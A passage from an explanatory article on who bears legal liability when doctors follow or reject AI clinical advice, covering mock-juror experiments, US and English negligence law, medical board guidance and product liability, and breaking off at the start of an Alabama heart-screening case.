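Participants judged a physician most favorably when the AI recommended standard care and she followed that advice. They judged her least favorably when she rejected it, because she then went against both the AI and accepted practice. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, they rated rejecting the advice and giving standard care as slightly less reasonable than accepting it.

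The researchers excluded about a third of the people who finished the survey, nearly all because they failed comprehension questions about the story. The exclusion rate differed across the four groups. If the groups started out about equal in size, the researchers kept roughly 78% of the people who read about accepting standard advice and 55% of those who read about rejecting non-standard advice. Such differences can distort a randomised comparison, but the results held when the researchers included the excluded people.

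Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included the physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, whereas US courts often leave the decision to a jury. All three groups rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it. For non-standard advice, no group's ratings differed significantly between accepting and rejecting it.

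Among US adults, however, the gap between accepting and rejecting standard advice was 0.71 points, compared with 1.90 in the original experiment. Tacconelli and colleagues describe the result as a replication, and the pattern is the same, but the incentive to follow the AI looks much weaker. This may be because attitudes to AI changed between 2020 and 2023. The new version also told participants to imagine themselves as jurors in a lawsuit, which may have made them more careful about condemning a doctor.

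The German physicians were more lenient than US laypeople overall, by about two-thirds of a point. They still rated a colleague more favorably for accepting the AI's standard advice (6.03) than for rejecting it (5.31). They came from four academic hospitals and may have less experience of lawsuits than court-appointed experts.

### Blame directed at hospitals

The experiments so far asked people to judge only the doctor. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied reactions to the hospital instead, in *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI*. In their first study, 299 people, nearly all in the UK, considered a patient's injury that involved an AI system alone, a physician alone, or both. They held the hospital most responsible when the AI acted alone (an average rating of 5.80), less when a physician and AI worked together (5.10), and least when a physician acted alone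 (4.67). Their likelihood of complaining or taking legal action followed the same order.

According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare’s AI problem isn’t technology, it’s trust*, the second study, with 602 people, divided collaboration into three arrangements. In the autonomous one, the AI does the main task and the physician has a limited oversight role. In the sequential one, the AI produces a result, which the physician then reviews or builds on. In the interactive one, the physician makes an independent assessment and incorporates the AI's input.

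| Average rating | Hospital is responsible | Would complain | Would take legal action |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5.59 | 5.43 | 4.62 |
| Autonomous collaboration | 5.68 | 5.49 | 4.64 |
| Sequential collaboration | 5.38 | 5.20 | 4.34 |
| Interactive collaboration | 4.87 | 4.65 | 4.09 |
| Physician alone | 4.82 | 4.43 | 3.72 |

Sequential collaboration, in which a physician checks the AI's result afterwards, is the usual form of human oversight. It did not significantly reduce blame for the hospital compared with using the AI alone, so participants seem to have given the hospital little credit for the check. Interactive collaboration reduced responsibility and complaints to about the level for a physician alone. Its effect on legal action was less certain, because that rating did not differ significantly from the rating for the AI alone or for a physician alone.

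Cambridge Judge Business School suggests that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process. A hospital could follow that advice by changing its leaflets without giving its doctors more time to think. Participants responded to a description of the physician's role, so the studies cannot show that patients would be safer. The studies also measured only how much participants blamed the hospital, so they could not detect whether interactive collaboration moved blame from the hospital to the physician.

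A related experiment by some of the same researchers, summarised in UCSF CODEX's *CODEX Digest* (2026), suggests that this could happen. In the experiment, 652 US and UK adults read about a delayed diagnosis. They assigned less responsibility when the AI had acted alone than when physicians were involved, and consistently expected clinicians to take responsibility. Explaining how the AI had reached its conclusion did not substantially change their views of the physician's accountability. Together, the studies suggest that people blame the doctor more, and the hospital less, as the doctor's part in the decision grows. To confirm this, researchers would have to ask the same people about both the doctor and the hospital.

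In surveys, patients also hold more than one party responsible. Most of the more than 1,000 endoscopy patients in a worldwide survey agreed that hospitals and endoscopists are responsible for mistakes by devices that use AI, according to Medtech Insight's *Who is Responsible For AI Gone Wrong?* The review *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care* found that patients were unsure whether developers, hospitals or clinicians should answer for a malfunction, though one patient it quotes said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool."

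### What the experiments leave untested

The four possible outcomes of following or rejecting AI advice show how much of the problem these experiments cover.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The doctor follows the advice | **Untested.** The decision was correct, but the patient came to harm anyway. | 50.0% sided with the patient over a missed bleed and 63.5% over a missed cancer. Reasonableness was 5.77 for standard treatment and 5.09 for non-standard. |
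| The doctor rejects the advice | 72.9% sided with the patient over a missed bleed and 78.7% over a missed cancer. Reasonableness was 3.87 when the advice was standard and 4.55 when it was not. | **Untested.** The decision was correct, but the patient came to harm anyway. |

The reasonableness ratings come from the original experiment by Tobia and colleagues, who treat the advice as wrong if following it led to harm and as right if rejecting it led to harm.

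Doctors can be sued after correct decisions too. Suppose the AI wrongly reports no clot, and the night-shift doctor overrides it and starts a blood thinner, which causes a fatal bleed. Jurors might admire the doctor's judgment or punish the departure from the AI's advice, and we cannot tell which from these experiments.

Both of Bernstein's experiments concern abnormalities that a radiologist failed to report, so even the two tested cells don't cover patients harmed by needless treatment. If the embolism software correctly finds no clot and the doctor treats anyway, the doctor has rejected correct advice, like the radiologist whom 72.9% of participants judged against. But people may judge this doctor differently because the error was unnecessary treatment rather than a missed finding.

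### From a short story to a verdict

A real juror would hear far more than these participants read. Lawyers would argue over what the doctor should have noticed, and medical experts would disagree about whether to trust the software. Tobia and colleagues accept that such testimony might change the results. A juror might also see the doctor in person and learn how many other patients were waiting.

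Jurors have to agree on a verdict, but participants in these experiments did not have to agree with one another. Deliberation could widen the differences. Suppose 12 jurors were drawn independently from the groups that judged the missed bleed. A majority would initially favour the patient in about 92% of juries if the AI had found the bleed, and in about 39% if the AI had missed it. If the initial majority usually prevailed, the 23-point gap between individuals would grow to more than 50 points between juries. Deliberation could also narrow the gap, for example if one juror persuaded the others that radiologists have to dismiss false alarms every day.

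Most malpractice cases settle before a jury decides them. Tobia and colleagues argue that the experiments still matter because both sides negotiate with a likely verdict in mind. That seems right, but lawyers negotiating a settlement would need to know how a jury would treat their particular facts. They can learn little from a 17-point difference in an online experiment beyond the direction of the effect.

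All these stories also begin after the patient has come to harm. A doctor choosing what to do has to consider how likely harm is in the first place:

$$P(\text{found liable}) = P(\text{harm}) \times P(\text{found liable} \mid \text{harm})$$

The experiments estimate something like the last term. A choice that jurors judge harshly can still be legally safer if it harms far fewer patients.

### The expectation of perfect judgment

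Patil, Myers and Lu-Myers argue in JAMA Health Forum (2025) that society expects doctors to know exactly when to override AI. Hospitals want doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors, but also hold them responsible for recognising when it is wrong. Doctors have little legal guidance. Since people may blame a doctor for either following or overriding the AI after a bad outcome, she could avoid blame only by being right every time.

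In an interview in Texas McCombs' *Guiding Doctors in the Age of AI*, Patil attributes this to "superhumanization", the belief that doctors have extraordinary mental, physical and moral capacities. She expects the pressure to make doctors second-guess themselves and make worse decisions. The evidence for this prediction comes from research on anxious decision-makers in general, and she acknowledges that "we're extrapolating" to doctors.

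Bernstein's first experiment supports part of the argument. Unless they knew the AI's error rate, half or more of the participants blamed the radiologist for a missed bleed, whether or not the radiologist had agreed with the AI. But the experiment also suggests that people are less demanding than the word "superhuman" implies. Half of the participants excused a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI also missed, and about two-thirds did so once they knew how rarely the AI was wrong when it reported no bleed. People seem able to accept that a sensible decision can turn out badly if they are told the error rate.

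Patil and colleagues want hospitals to take on some of the burden. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, they propose checklists for evaluating AI advice, simulation training, and records of clinical outcomes that show where the AI helps and where it fails. Those records would help doctors judge how much weight to give a clear result. After an injury, they could also provide the kind of error rate that made Bernstein's participants more forgiving.

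### Whether fear of blame changes what doctors do

Given these findings, doctors may have a motive for defensive deference, which means following advice they doubt in order to protect themselves. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports the concern that such biases give radiologists an incentive not to disagree with AI.

A doctor's legal motive to accept AI advice is strongest when she only slightly prefers to reject it. Suppose jurors blame a doctor 72.9% of the time when she rejects advice and harm follows, and 50.0% of the time when she accepts it and harm follows. If rejecting the advice would harm 5% of patients like hers, her risk of being found liable for rejecting it is about 3.6%. Accepting it is legally safer only if that would harm fewer than about 7.3% of them. If she thinks accepting it would harm 6%, she can reduce her legal risk by choosing the slightly worse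 option for the patient. If she thinks it would harm 20%, accepting it would be worse for both of them.

That sum uses percentages from two different decisions. The 72.9% applies to a radiologist who rejected an alert, and the 50.0% to one who agreed with a clear result. Bernstein did not test how jurors treat a doctor who accepts a false alert and harms the patient, so the sum cannot show whether accepting a doubtful alert is legally safer. The experiments on chemotherapy do compare both responses to the same advice, and participants judged it more reasonable to accept standard recommendations than to reject them, but no one knows what reasonableness rating would correspond to losing a lawsuit.

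A doctor who doubts an alert can often avoid deciding whether to follow it by ordering another test. Suppose 50 of 100 alerts for bleeds are false. A radiologist using her own judgment would correctly dismiss 40 of the false alerts but also dismiss one real bleed. If she instead orders a second scan for all 41 because she fears a lawsuit, 40 scans will find nothing and one will find the bleed. Many patients would want the second scan. Extra testing becomes wasteful when she orders it only for the record and the result could not reasonably change the treatment.

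None of the juror experiments involved doctors treating patients, so they cannot show that any of this happens. Tacconelli and colleagues doubt that doctors mechanically consider how a jury would see each decision. They suggest that malpractice norms may reach doctors indirectly, through hospital policies, professional guidance and insurers' demands. Doctors might then defer to the AI more often without thinking about a jury.

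There is better evidence that doctors fear legal liability. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress, the third most common. It also cites a European survey in which 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI system's harmful outcome, while another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer. Some institutions keep the AI's findings permanently on the stored images, so a radiologist who rejects an alert knows that a patient's lawyer may later find that alert. Clinicians in simulated consultations run by Lawton and colleagues also expected to be liable whatever happened.

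A doctor can fear being sued and still reject bad advice, so the fear alone does not show why doctors defer to AI. Experiments on automation bias do not show this either, because they mostly record whether a clinician accepted wrong advice, not whether she privately doubted it. A direct test would randomly tell some doctors that they could not be sued for disagreeing with the AI, then ask all of them how likely the AI is to be right before asking for their decision. If the protected doctors rejected more of the advice they doubted, the difference would be defensive deference. If both groups accepted it equally often, legal protection alone would probably not make doctors better reviewers.

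## When a clinician is negligent for following or rejecting AI

Legal negligence is a narrower question than who deserves blame, though jurors' sympathies still matter to a doctor facing a lawsuit. To win a negligence claim, a patient or the patient's family must show that each of four elements is more likely true than not: the doctor owed the patient a duty of care, the doctor breached that duty by falling below the standard of care, the breach caused harm, and the harm is of a kind the law compensates (damage). The standard of care is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician in the circumstances.

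### The four elements in the embolism case

Suppose again that the night-shift doctor accepts the software's clear result, and the patient dies of a clot before the radiologist arrives at eight. Duty and damage are easy to prove, because the doctor had taken on the patient's care and the patient died. If the radiologist had found the clot at eight and the patient had recovered fully, the doctor's decision would have caused no damage, and a claim would fail however careless the doctor had been.

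Breach is harder to decide. The court compares the doctor with a competent emergency doctor, not with a radiologist, and makes no allowance for inexperience. But *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026), an analysis of English law, explains that extra knowledge does count against a defendant. A doctor who knows that the software misses clots on blurred scans has to act on that knowledge, even if most colleagues don't know about the problem.

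How much care the law requires depends on the size of the risk, how serious the harm would be, what a precaution would cost and how useful the doctor's conduct was. The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula, in which failing to take a precaution is negligent if

$$B < P \times L$$

where $B$ is the burden of the precaution, $P$ the probability of harm without it and $L$ the size of the loss. Berz notes that the formula is not part of English law, but regards it as a fair picture of the weighing that English judges do without numbers.

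If a clot seemed 50% likely before the scan, it is still nearly 7% likely after a clear result. About 30% of patients with an untreated clot die, compared with perhaps 5% of those treated, so leaving this patient untreated adds a risk of death of about 1.7%, or one in 60. If a clot seemed only 15% likely before the scan, the added risk is about one in 320. These figures overstate the danger of waiting five hours, because the 30% describes patients who never get treatment. Even so, calling an on-call radiologist takes a few minutes, and a doctor with a strong suspicion would struggle to justify not doing it. If there is no radiologist to call, waiting is much easier to defend, because the precaution is then a blood thinner, which might itself kill the patient.

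The patient's death does not prove a breach, because the software misses some clots however carefully doctors use it. Claimants sometimes rely on the doctrine of res ipsa loquitur ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets a court infer carelessness from an accident that proper care would normally prevent. Berz expects the doctrine to be of little help in cases of AI error, because even well-tested systems produce false results and several organisations share control over them.

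If a doctor using an approved AI tool breaches their duty of care, the breach will usually be in how they used it, for example by relying on it for a kind of scan that its instructions exclude. Using an approved tool whose reasoning nobody can inspect is not in itself a breach, just as it is not a breach to prescribe a drug whose mechanism is uncertain. But Berz considers using a device that lacks the required regulatory approval strong evidence of negligence in the UK and the EU.

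The family must also prove causation, which means showing that the patient would probably have survived with proper care. If treatment never kills anyone who would otherwise have lived, the share of untreated deaths that it would have prevented is

$$\frac{r_{\text{untreated}} - r_{\text{treated}}}{r_{\text{untreated}}}$$

where $r$ is the risk of death. With 30% untreated and between 2% and 8% treated, the answer is between 73% and 93%. It passes 50% whenever going untreated more than doubles the risk, and an English court considered such a "doubling of the risk" test in a case about oral contraceptives and cardiovascular injury. But Berz stresses that judges are reluctant to decide what happened to one person from population figures alone. This patient died within five hours, and patients who die that quickly may be the ones a blood thinner is least likely to save. If the alleged breach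 was a failure to phone the radiologist, the family must also show that the radiologist would probably have recognised the clot.

### Eight scenarios for AI advice

*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, JAMA, 2019) is the best-known analysis of a US physician's legal position. They started from the rule that a physician is liable only if she departs from the standard of care and this injures the patient. They distinguished cases by whether the AI's advice is standard or non-standard, whether it is right or wrong for the patient, and whether the physician follows or rejects it.

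| AI's advice | Physician follows it | Physician rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, right for this patient | Good outcome, not liable | Injury, **liable** |
| Standard care, wrong for this patient | Injury, not liable | Good outcome, not liable |
| Non-standard care, right for this patient | Good outcome, not liable | Injury, not liable |
| Non-standard care, wrong for this patient | Injury, **liable** | Good outcome, not liable |

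The table assumes that a physician who rejects standard advice gives non-standard care, and that one who rejects non-standard advice gives standard care. She is liable in only two of the eight scenarios, and in both she would be equally liable without the AI. Following the AI's advice does not excuse non-standard treatment, and she is not liable for rejecting advice that was correct but non-standard.

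Physicians who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have an incentive to use AI only to confirm the standard care they already planned to give. MedTech Dive reports that the three law professors identified this incentive and saw that it would leave patients worse off. In the earlier example, where the doctor is right in 80% of cases and the software in 90%, a doctor who follows the software only when it agrees with her gets none of the ten extra correct answers per 100 cases that she would get by always following it.

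According to HealthExec, the professors thought courts would probably accept reliance on AI as a defence for non-standard care well before they held physicians liable for rejecting AI advice. In the table, the bottom left cell would change before the cell above it on the right, where a physician rejects unusual advice that would have helped. Mock jurors may already be moving that way, since the US adults in Tobia's experiment rated accepting non-standard advice as slightly more reasonable than rejecting it.

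The embolism case fits the table less neatly than a choice of drug dose does, because "no embolism" is a finding, not a treatment that can be standard or non-standard. Whether waiting was standard care depends on how competent emergency doctors treat a patient with a strongly suspected clot while waiting for a radiologist's report. If they would start a blood thinner regardless of the software, the doctor who waited departed from standard care, but if they would also wait, the decision is protected.

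### When using AI is itself standard care

Price and colleagues also foresaw that AI could become part of the standard of care, and US law may be making that easier. In May 2024 the American Law Institute, a body of lawyers whose summaries of the law influence state courts, approved its first restatement of medical malpractice law. Medical Economics (2025) describes it as a shift from strict reliance on customary practice towards reasonable care, so that courts can weigh evidence-based guidelines even where custom lags behind them. A patient could then argue that a physician and her colleagues should all have been using excellent software, whereas under a strict custom test she would not be liable for ignoring it as long as her colleagues ignored it too. State courts can choose whether to adopt the restatement.

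Doctors could be required to consult AI without being required to follow it. Similarly, an emergency doctor may have to order a CT scan for a suspected embolism, but she can still consider other evidence. If checking the software's result became standard practice, a doctor who never opened it would have departed from the standard, but one who compared it with the patient's symptoms and rejected it for a good reason would not.

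If the profession came to treat the AI's answer as final, the AI's advice would define standard care, and the two lower rows of the table would no longer apply. Physicians would be liable whenever rejecting the advice caused harm but never when following it did, which would give them a strong reason to follow advice they doubted.

Berz quotes a 2019 prediction by Michael Froomkin and colleagues that malpractice law will require doctors in some specialties to use diagnostic machines once the machines are demonstrably better. Berz disagrees, partly because a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in the case, and partly because a good average can hide poor results for kinds of patients who were rare in the training data.

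The second reason is the better one. The law holds doctors to an objective standard, so a below-average doctor can hardly defend ignoring the software by pointing out that some colleagues outperform it. An unusually skilled radiologist could argue that she outperforms it herself, but she would need evidence from her own record. Any doctor has a reason to doubt the software when the patient belongs to a group for which it performs badly.

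### The Bolam and Bolitho tests

English courts have used the same basic test of medical negligence since 1957. Under the Bolam test, a doctor is not negligent if she followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper. The test comes from Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee, in which a patient suffered severe injuries during electroconvulsive therapy that his doctors gave without relaxant drugs or restraints. Doctors at the time disagreed about whether to use them, and the hospital won.

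In Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority (1997), the court added that the supporting opinion must have a logical basis and that the experts must have weighed the risks and benefits. A judge can reject an opinion that does not meet these requirements. Berz cites a later case, Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority, as an example of courts examining a failure to use available diagnostic technology. In Berz's account, the chance of serious harm was small, but the decision not to refer the patient was still indefensible.

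If the night-shift doctor's lawyers found several respected emergency physicians who would also have waited after the AI reported no clot, that would probably satisfy Bolam. But a judge could find these experts' opinion illogical under Bolitho if the developer had published figures showing that the software finds only 60% of small clots on blurred scans, and the experts had not considered those figures.

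In their table, Price and colleagues assume one standard of care, whereas Bolam allows for several. While English doctors remain divided about how far to trust a new system, a doctor may lawfully follow or reject its advice. Doctors therefore do not have to guess which side a court will favour, but a patient may have no claim even if many good doctors would have treated her differently.

Official guidance can narrow a clinician's choice about whether to follow AI, because judges often use recommendations from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments and technologies for the health service, as evidence of responsible practice. Berz proposes that a doctor should have a duty to use or follow an AI system only if regulators have approved it, a body such as NICE has endorsed it, and doctors have enough information to judge its scope, limits and individual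 outputs. A doctor who then declined to use it would have to give a reason more specific than general unease about AI, such as that the patient was unlike those the system was designed for or had refused its use.

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, issued one on AI. It found that professionals may be liable for using AI negligently and for failing to use it when a competent colleague would have, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* (2026). Like Berz, the taskforce concluded that ordinary negligence law can handle such cases. Its statement covers professions in general and, as the law firm Stevens & Bolton notes, does not bind courts.

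### "The AI recommended it" and "I could not see why"

Neither excuse works by itself in either country, but both can form part of a good defence.

In the US, physicians who gave standard care do not currently need the defence that "the AI recommended it", and it is not enough to protect those who did not. Price and colleagues predict that it will become a defence for non-standard care, but this has not yet been tested in court. Lawyers and managers who advise US clinicians tell them not to count on it. One told The Hospitalist that clinicians are "still liable for making a bad decision, even if AI is driving that." The advice is sound as a precaution, but it does not address whether a decision based on a reliable system was bad in the first place.

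In England, the excuse is stronger if NICE has endorsed the system and the doctor used it as intended. Berz thinks relying on the system would then normally count as reasonable practice, unless the doctor ignored a known limitation or other evidence about the patient. The night-shift doctor had such evidence in the fast pulse and the dark branch, so an endorsement would help less than if the patient's symptoms had been mild.

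Not understanding why an AI gave its advice is a fairly good reason for a doctor to reject the advice, but a weaker excuse for following it. In Berz's view, a recommendation that a doctor cannot question is a poor basis for a duty to comply. A US physician who rejects unexplained advice and gives standard care does not need this excuse.

An AI's opacity is a poor excuse for following its advice. Berz argues that when a mistake could be fatal, the lack of a visible rationale may itself oblige the doctor to investigate further, for example with a conventional test. If that test agrees with the AI, the doctor can rely on the result even if the AI's reasoning is opaque. Ridley reports in *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* that Price and colleagues advised physicians in the US to learn when to apply an algorithm and how much confidence to place in it. Not understanding the software's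 reasoning is a weak defense for a physician who could have looked up its error rate.

The weak part of Berz's proposal is its reliance on explanations. Berz suggests that heatmaps can connect the software's statistics with a doctor's reasoning, and that a doctor may be liable for ignoring a heatmap that contradicts the AI's prediction. But in Jabbour's experiment, heatmaps that highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray did little to protect clinicians from biased predictions. If most competent clinicians miss such a clue, a court applying the ordinary standard should hesitate to find a doctor negligent for missing it. Evidence of how often the system fails for similar patients would be a fairer basis for judging the doctor.

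### What US medical boards expect

The state board that licenses a doctor can also discipline her, whether or not a patient sues, but it does not award compensation. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents these boards, adopted the report *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024). According to Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024), the report holds physicians accountable for how they use AI and for the outcomes, and recommends AI only as a supplement to their own decisions. Payne's *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors* (2024) reports that the doctor remains responsible even if the hospital supplied the system.

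Holding doctors accountable for outcomes goes further than negligence law, under which a doctor who took reasonable care is not liable for a bad result. The report is not binding, but a patient's lawyer could cite it as evidence of what the profession expects. Individual medical boards can also adopt its approach in their own policies. The New Mexico Medical Board's *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2024) applies to doctors regardless of who brought the AI into the practice.

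The FSMB has not withdrawn its 2024 position. In 2026 it set up a workgroup to build on that position and draft recommendations or model guidelines for the boards. The group will concentrate on AI that performs clinical tasks with little or no direct physician supervision. "The physician remains responsible" is hard to apply to such systems, because there may be no physician who made the decision.

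### The duty to look for discriminatory tools

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies the ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include AI and paper flowcharts. According to the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, organisations covered by the rule have continuing duties to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. These duties took effect on 1 May 2025, according to McDermott Will & Schulte's *Section 1557 patient care decision support tools* (2025).

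The duty to search plainly covers a risk score that includes the patient's age, but it may not cover an image reader that receives only the scan and not the patient's sex, even if the software misses more clots in women. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such software, but a hospital that checks only the list of inputs would not discover the problem.

The provision on decision tools is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that extended the definition of sex discrimination to include gender identity, but a notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirms that the rest of the rule stands.

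In July 2026 the US health department, HHS, stopped treating unintended racial disparities as violations of Title VI, an older civil rights law. Statistical disparities can now serve only as evidence of intent to discriminate. The change is limited to Title VI, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations* (2026). But the Section 1557 rule borrows some of its specific prohibitions from the Title VI regulations, so its general ban on discrimination may become harder to enforce against software that unintentionally harms a racial group. The rule's duties to identify tools and reduce risk do not mention intent.

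Section 1557 places these duties on the organisation, usually the hospital, not on an employed doctor. They could still affect a negligence claim against the doctor. If the hospital found that its embolism software misses more clots in older patients and warned the staff, a doctor who relied on a negative result for an 85-year-old would have to explain why. Berz thinks a doctor in England may also have to tell the patient about such a known weakness, because patients are entitled to hear about risks that a reasonable person in their position would consider significant.

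### How few cases courts have decided

This rests mostly on general principles, because courts have decided very few cases about medical AI. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, Mello and Guha (2024) looked for guidance in cases about software errors more generally. They analysed more than 800 tort cases (civil claims for harm), according to Stanford Medicine, and found 51 in which AI or other software had caused physical injury. They described the signals from this case law as "somewhat faint".

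Older software cases offer little help in deciding whether it was reasonable to trust a system that everyone knew would sometimes be wrong. Many complaints about software concern a defect, such as a program that displays the wrong patient's dose, and a court can ask whether the program did what its designers intended. But an embolism detector that misses a clot may be working as designed, so the court has to decide whether relying on it was reasonable.

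The position had changed little by late 2026. There appears to be no published ruling from 2025 or 2026 on whether a clinician was negligent to follow or reject AI advice, although a lower court's decision could easily be missed. In July 2026 the barristers' chambers 4 Pump Court said that few AI liability cases in England had reached the courts. One reason is that malpractice cases can take years. Another is that most settle privately, as Penn State points out, so some disputes over AI advice may already have ended without a public record.

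The lack of rulings leaves doctors at risk, because lawyers negotiating a settlement have to guess how a court would rule, and a cautious insurer may pay a claim that the doctor would have won. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, advise healthcare organisations to assess the legal risk of each tool separately, which is sensible because a program that drafts letters has so little in common with one that rules out blood clots.

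### What records can prove

Because there are so few precedents, a case may depend on what the doctor and the hospital wrote down. The night-shift doctor's note might read only "CT: AI negative. Review at 8." It might instead record the doctor's doubts and reasons, as in "CT: AI negative, but image blurred and one lower branch looks dark. Clot still possible. Bleeding ulcer last week, so thinner held. No radiologist available. Recheck hourly."

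The second note is better evidence of reasonable care because it shows that the doctor weighed the risks and had a reason to wait. But the family's lawyer will also use it to prove that the doctor saw the dark branch and still thought a clot was possible. With the first note, the lawyer would need other evidence that the doctor noticed anything, but the doctor would have little evidence of having given the decision any thought. If the doctor promised hourly checks and made none, the second note becomes the family's strongest evidence.

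A note is especially useful to a doctor who overrides the AI. English courts expect an explanation when a doctor departs from established guidance and may infer negligence if she has none. The note should give a reason specific to the patient, such as "AI flagged a clot at a lymph node; no clot on adjacent slices". A standard phrase such as "AI result reviewed, clinical judgment applied" is weak evidence, and a lawyer who finds it in 400 other records can use it to argue that the doctor reviewed nothing.

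The software's log can confirm or contradict the doctor's account. It may show whether the software processed the scan, what result it displayed and when the doctor opened it. A log showing that the images were open for eight seconds would undermine a doctor's claim to have studied them carefully. But the log cannot show that the doctor was right to trust the result, and a recorded confidence score of 97% does not prove that the software was right 97% of the time in similar patients.

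A court can also hold missing records against a party that had a duty to keep them. Berz compares two English cases. In Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Company, an employer had failed to measure noise levels as the law required, so the court looked more favourably on the worker's evidence. In Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan, the court refused to hold a missing call log against the defendant because nobody had a duty to keep it. A hospital that deletes AI outputs it was obliged to keep could expect to be treated like the employer in Keefe. Berz adds that a party that uses a black box may not be allowed to benefit from its opacity.

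For AI systems, that duty is not yet settled. The EU's AI Act will require hospitals to keep the logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, but for medical devices the requirement does not start until August 2028. Six months is also short, because a family may take years to sue. By then the developer may have updated the software several times, and running the old scan through the new version would not show what the doctor originally saw.

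## When the developer or the hospital is liable

A negligence claim against the night-shift doctor can fail because the doctor acted reasonably, even if the software was badly designed or the hospital badly run. The family can also sue the developer for selling a defective product, and the hospital for its own mistakes or those of its staff. Each claim needs different evidence, and the developer and the hospital hold most of it.

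### Product liability for software

Product liability makes a company pay for harm caused by a defect in what it sells. Under strict liability, the patient has to prove the defect and the injury it caused, but not that anyone at the company was careless. A defect can be a flaw in a single item, such as a cracked syringe, but every copy of a software product is the same, so claims about software usually concern its design or its warnings.

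In many US states, a patient who alleges a design defect must show that the developer could have used a reasonable alternative design that would have prevented the harm. The obvious alternative for the embolism software is a lower threshold for reporting a clot. Suppose this would raise its sensitivity from 93% to 96% but cut its specificity from 98% to 90%. In 1,000 scans, of which 150 show a clot, the software would miss an average of 6 clots instead of 10.5 and raise 85 false alarms instead of 17, or about 15 extra false alarms for each extra clot found. The family's expert would say the change is worthwhile if a radiologist checks every alarm, and the developer's expert would reply that doctors ignore software that raises so many false alarms.

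A failure-to-warn claim may be easier because the family does not have to propose a better design. If the developer advertised 93% but knew that its software found only 60% of small clots on blurred scans, the family has to show that the developer should have disclosed the 60% figure and that the doctor would have acted differently on learning it.

Some US courts have refused to treat software as a product, classing it as a service or as information, but this is changing. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the design of a chatbot app to go ahead. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026), Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, says courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does.

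Federal law also blocks most state claims about the design and warnings of the highest-risk devices, which the FDA approves individually after reviewing evidence of safety and effectiveness. This protection usually does not cover devices that the FDA clears because they resemble an earlier product, which include much image-reading software.

Opacity makes a defect hard to prove. One missed clot isn't enough, because a well-designed detector also misses some. The family's expert can't find a faulty line of code either, because no line in a neural network determines what counts as blur. But the expert could run the same version of the software on several hundred confirmed clots and compare its error rate with the advertised rate or a competitor's. This test requires no explanation of any single output, but it does require the old version, a suitable set of scans and a lot of money. A lawyer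 might reasonably turn down a claim worth less than the testing would cost.

### The learned intermediary and the label

Under the learned intermediary rule, makers of prescription drugs and many medical devices meet their duty to warn by adequately warning the doctor, who is then expected to weigh the risk for the patient. If the embolism software's instructions disclose the 60% figure and the doctor ignores it, the patient's failure-to-warn claim against the developer will probably fail, leaving a negligence claim against the doctor.

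The rule makes sense for drugs. A doctor who knows that a pill can damage the kidneys can test the patient's kidneys and choose another pill. A warning that software "may produce incorrect results" gives her no similar way to protect the patient, because it applies equally to every result. A court should ask whether the warning would have helped a doctor decide which results to distrust.

It is also unclear who the intermediary is. The developer of hospital software usually sends its instructions to the hospital, and the doctor on duty may never see them. If the hospital's managers received the 60% figure and did not pass it on to doctors, the developer could argue that it had warned a knowledgeable buyer. The family could answer that the rule depends on a warning reaching someone who treats patients. Courts have not settled how the rule applies to AI.

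Many developers label their software as support for the clinician, who makes the decision. The label does not excuse a defect, but it helps the developer argue in court that its product made no medical decision, that the doctor had a duty to check, and that her failure to do so was the real cause of the injury. Each argument moves the loss towards the doctor, who becomes the liability sink described earlier. How convincing the arguments are depends on whether she could have checked, and the label does not give her that ability. For example, a doctor working alone at night who is not a radiologist may be unable to read the CT scan herself.

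### The Alabama heart-screening case

The wrongful-death case *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al.* shows how such an arrangement can benefit a developer. The Alabama Supreme Court issued its judgment on 26 May 2023 (SC-2022-0847, available on Justia).

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died the previous December of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. The clinic belonged to two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor, who licensed a screening program from a Texas company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees typed them into software that labelled each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

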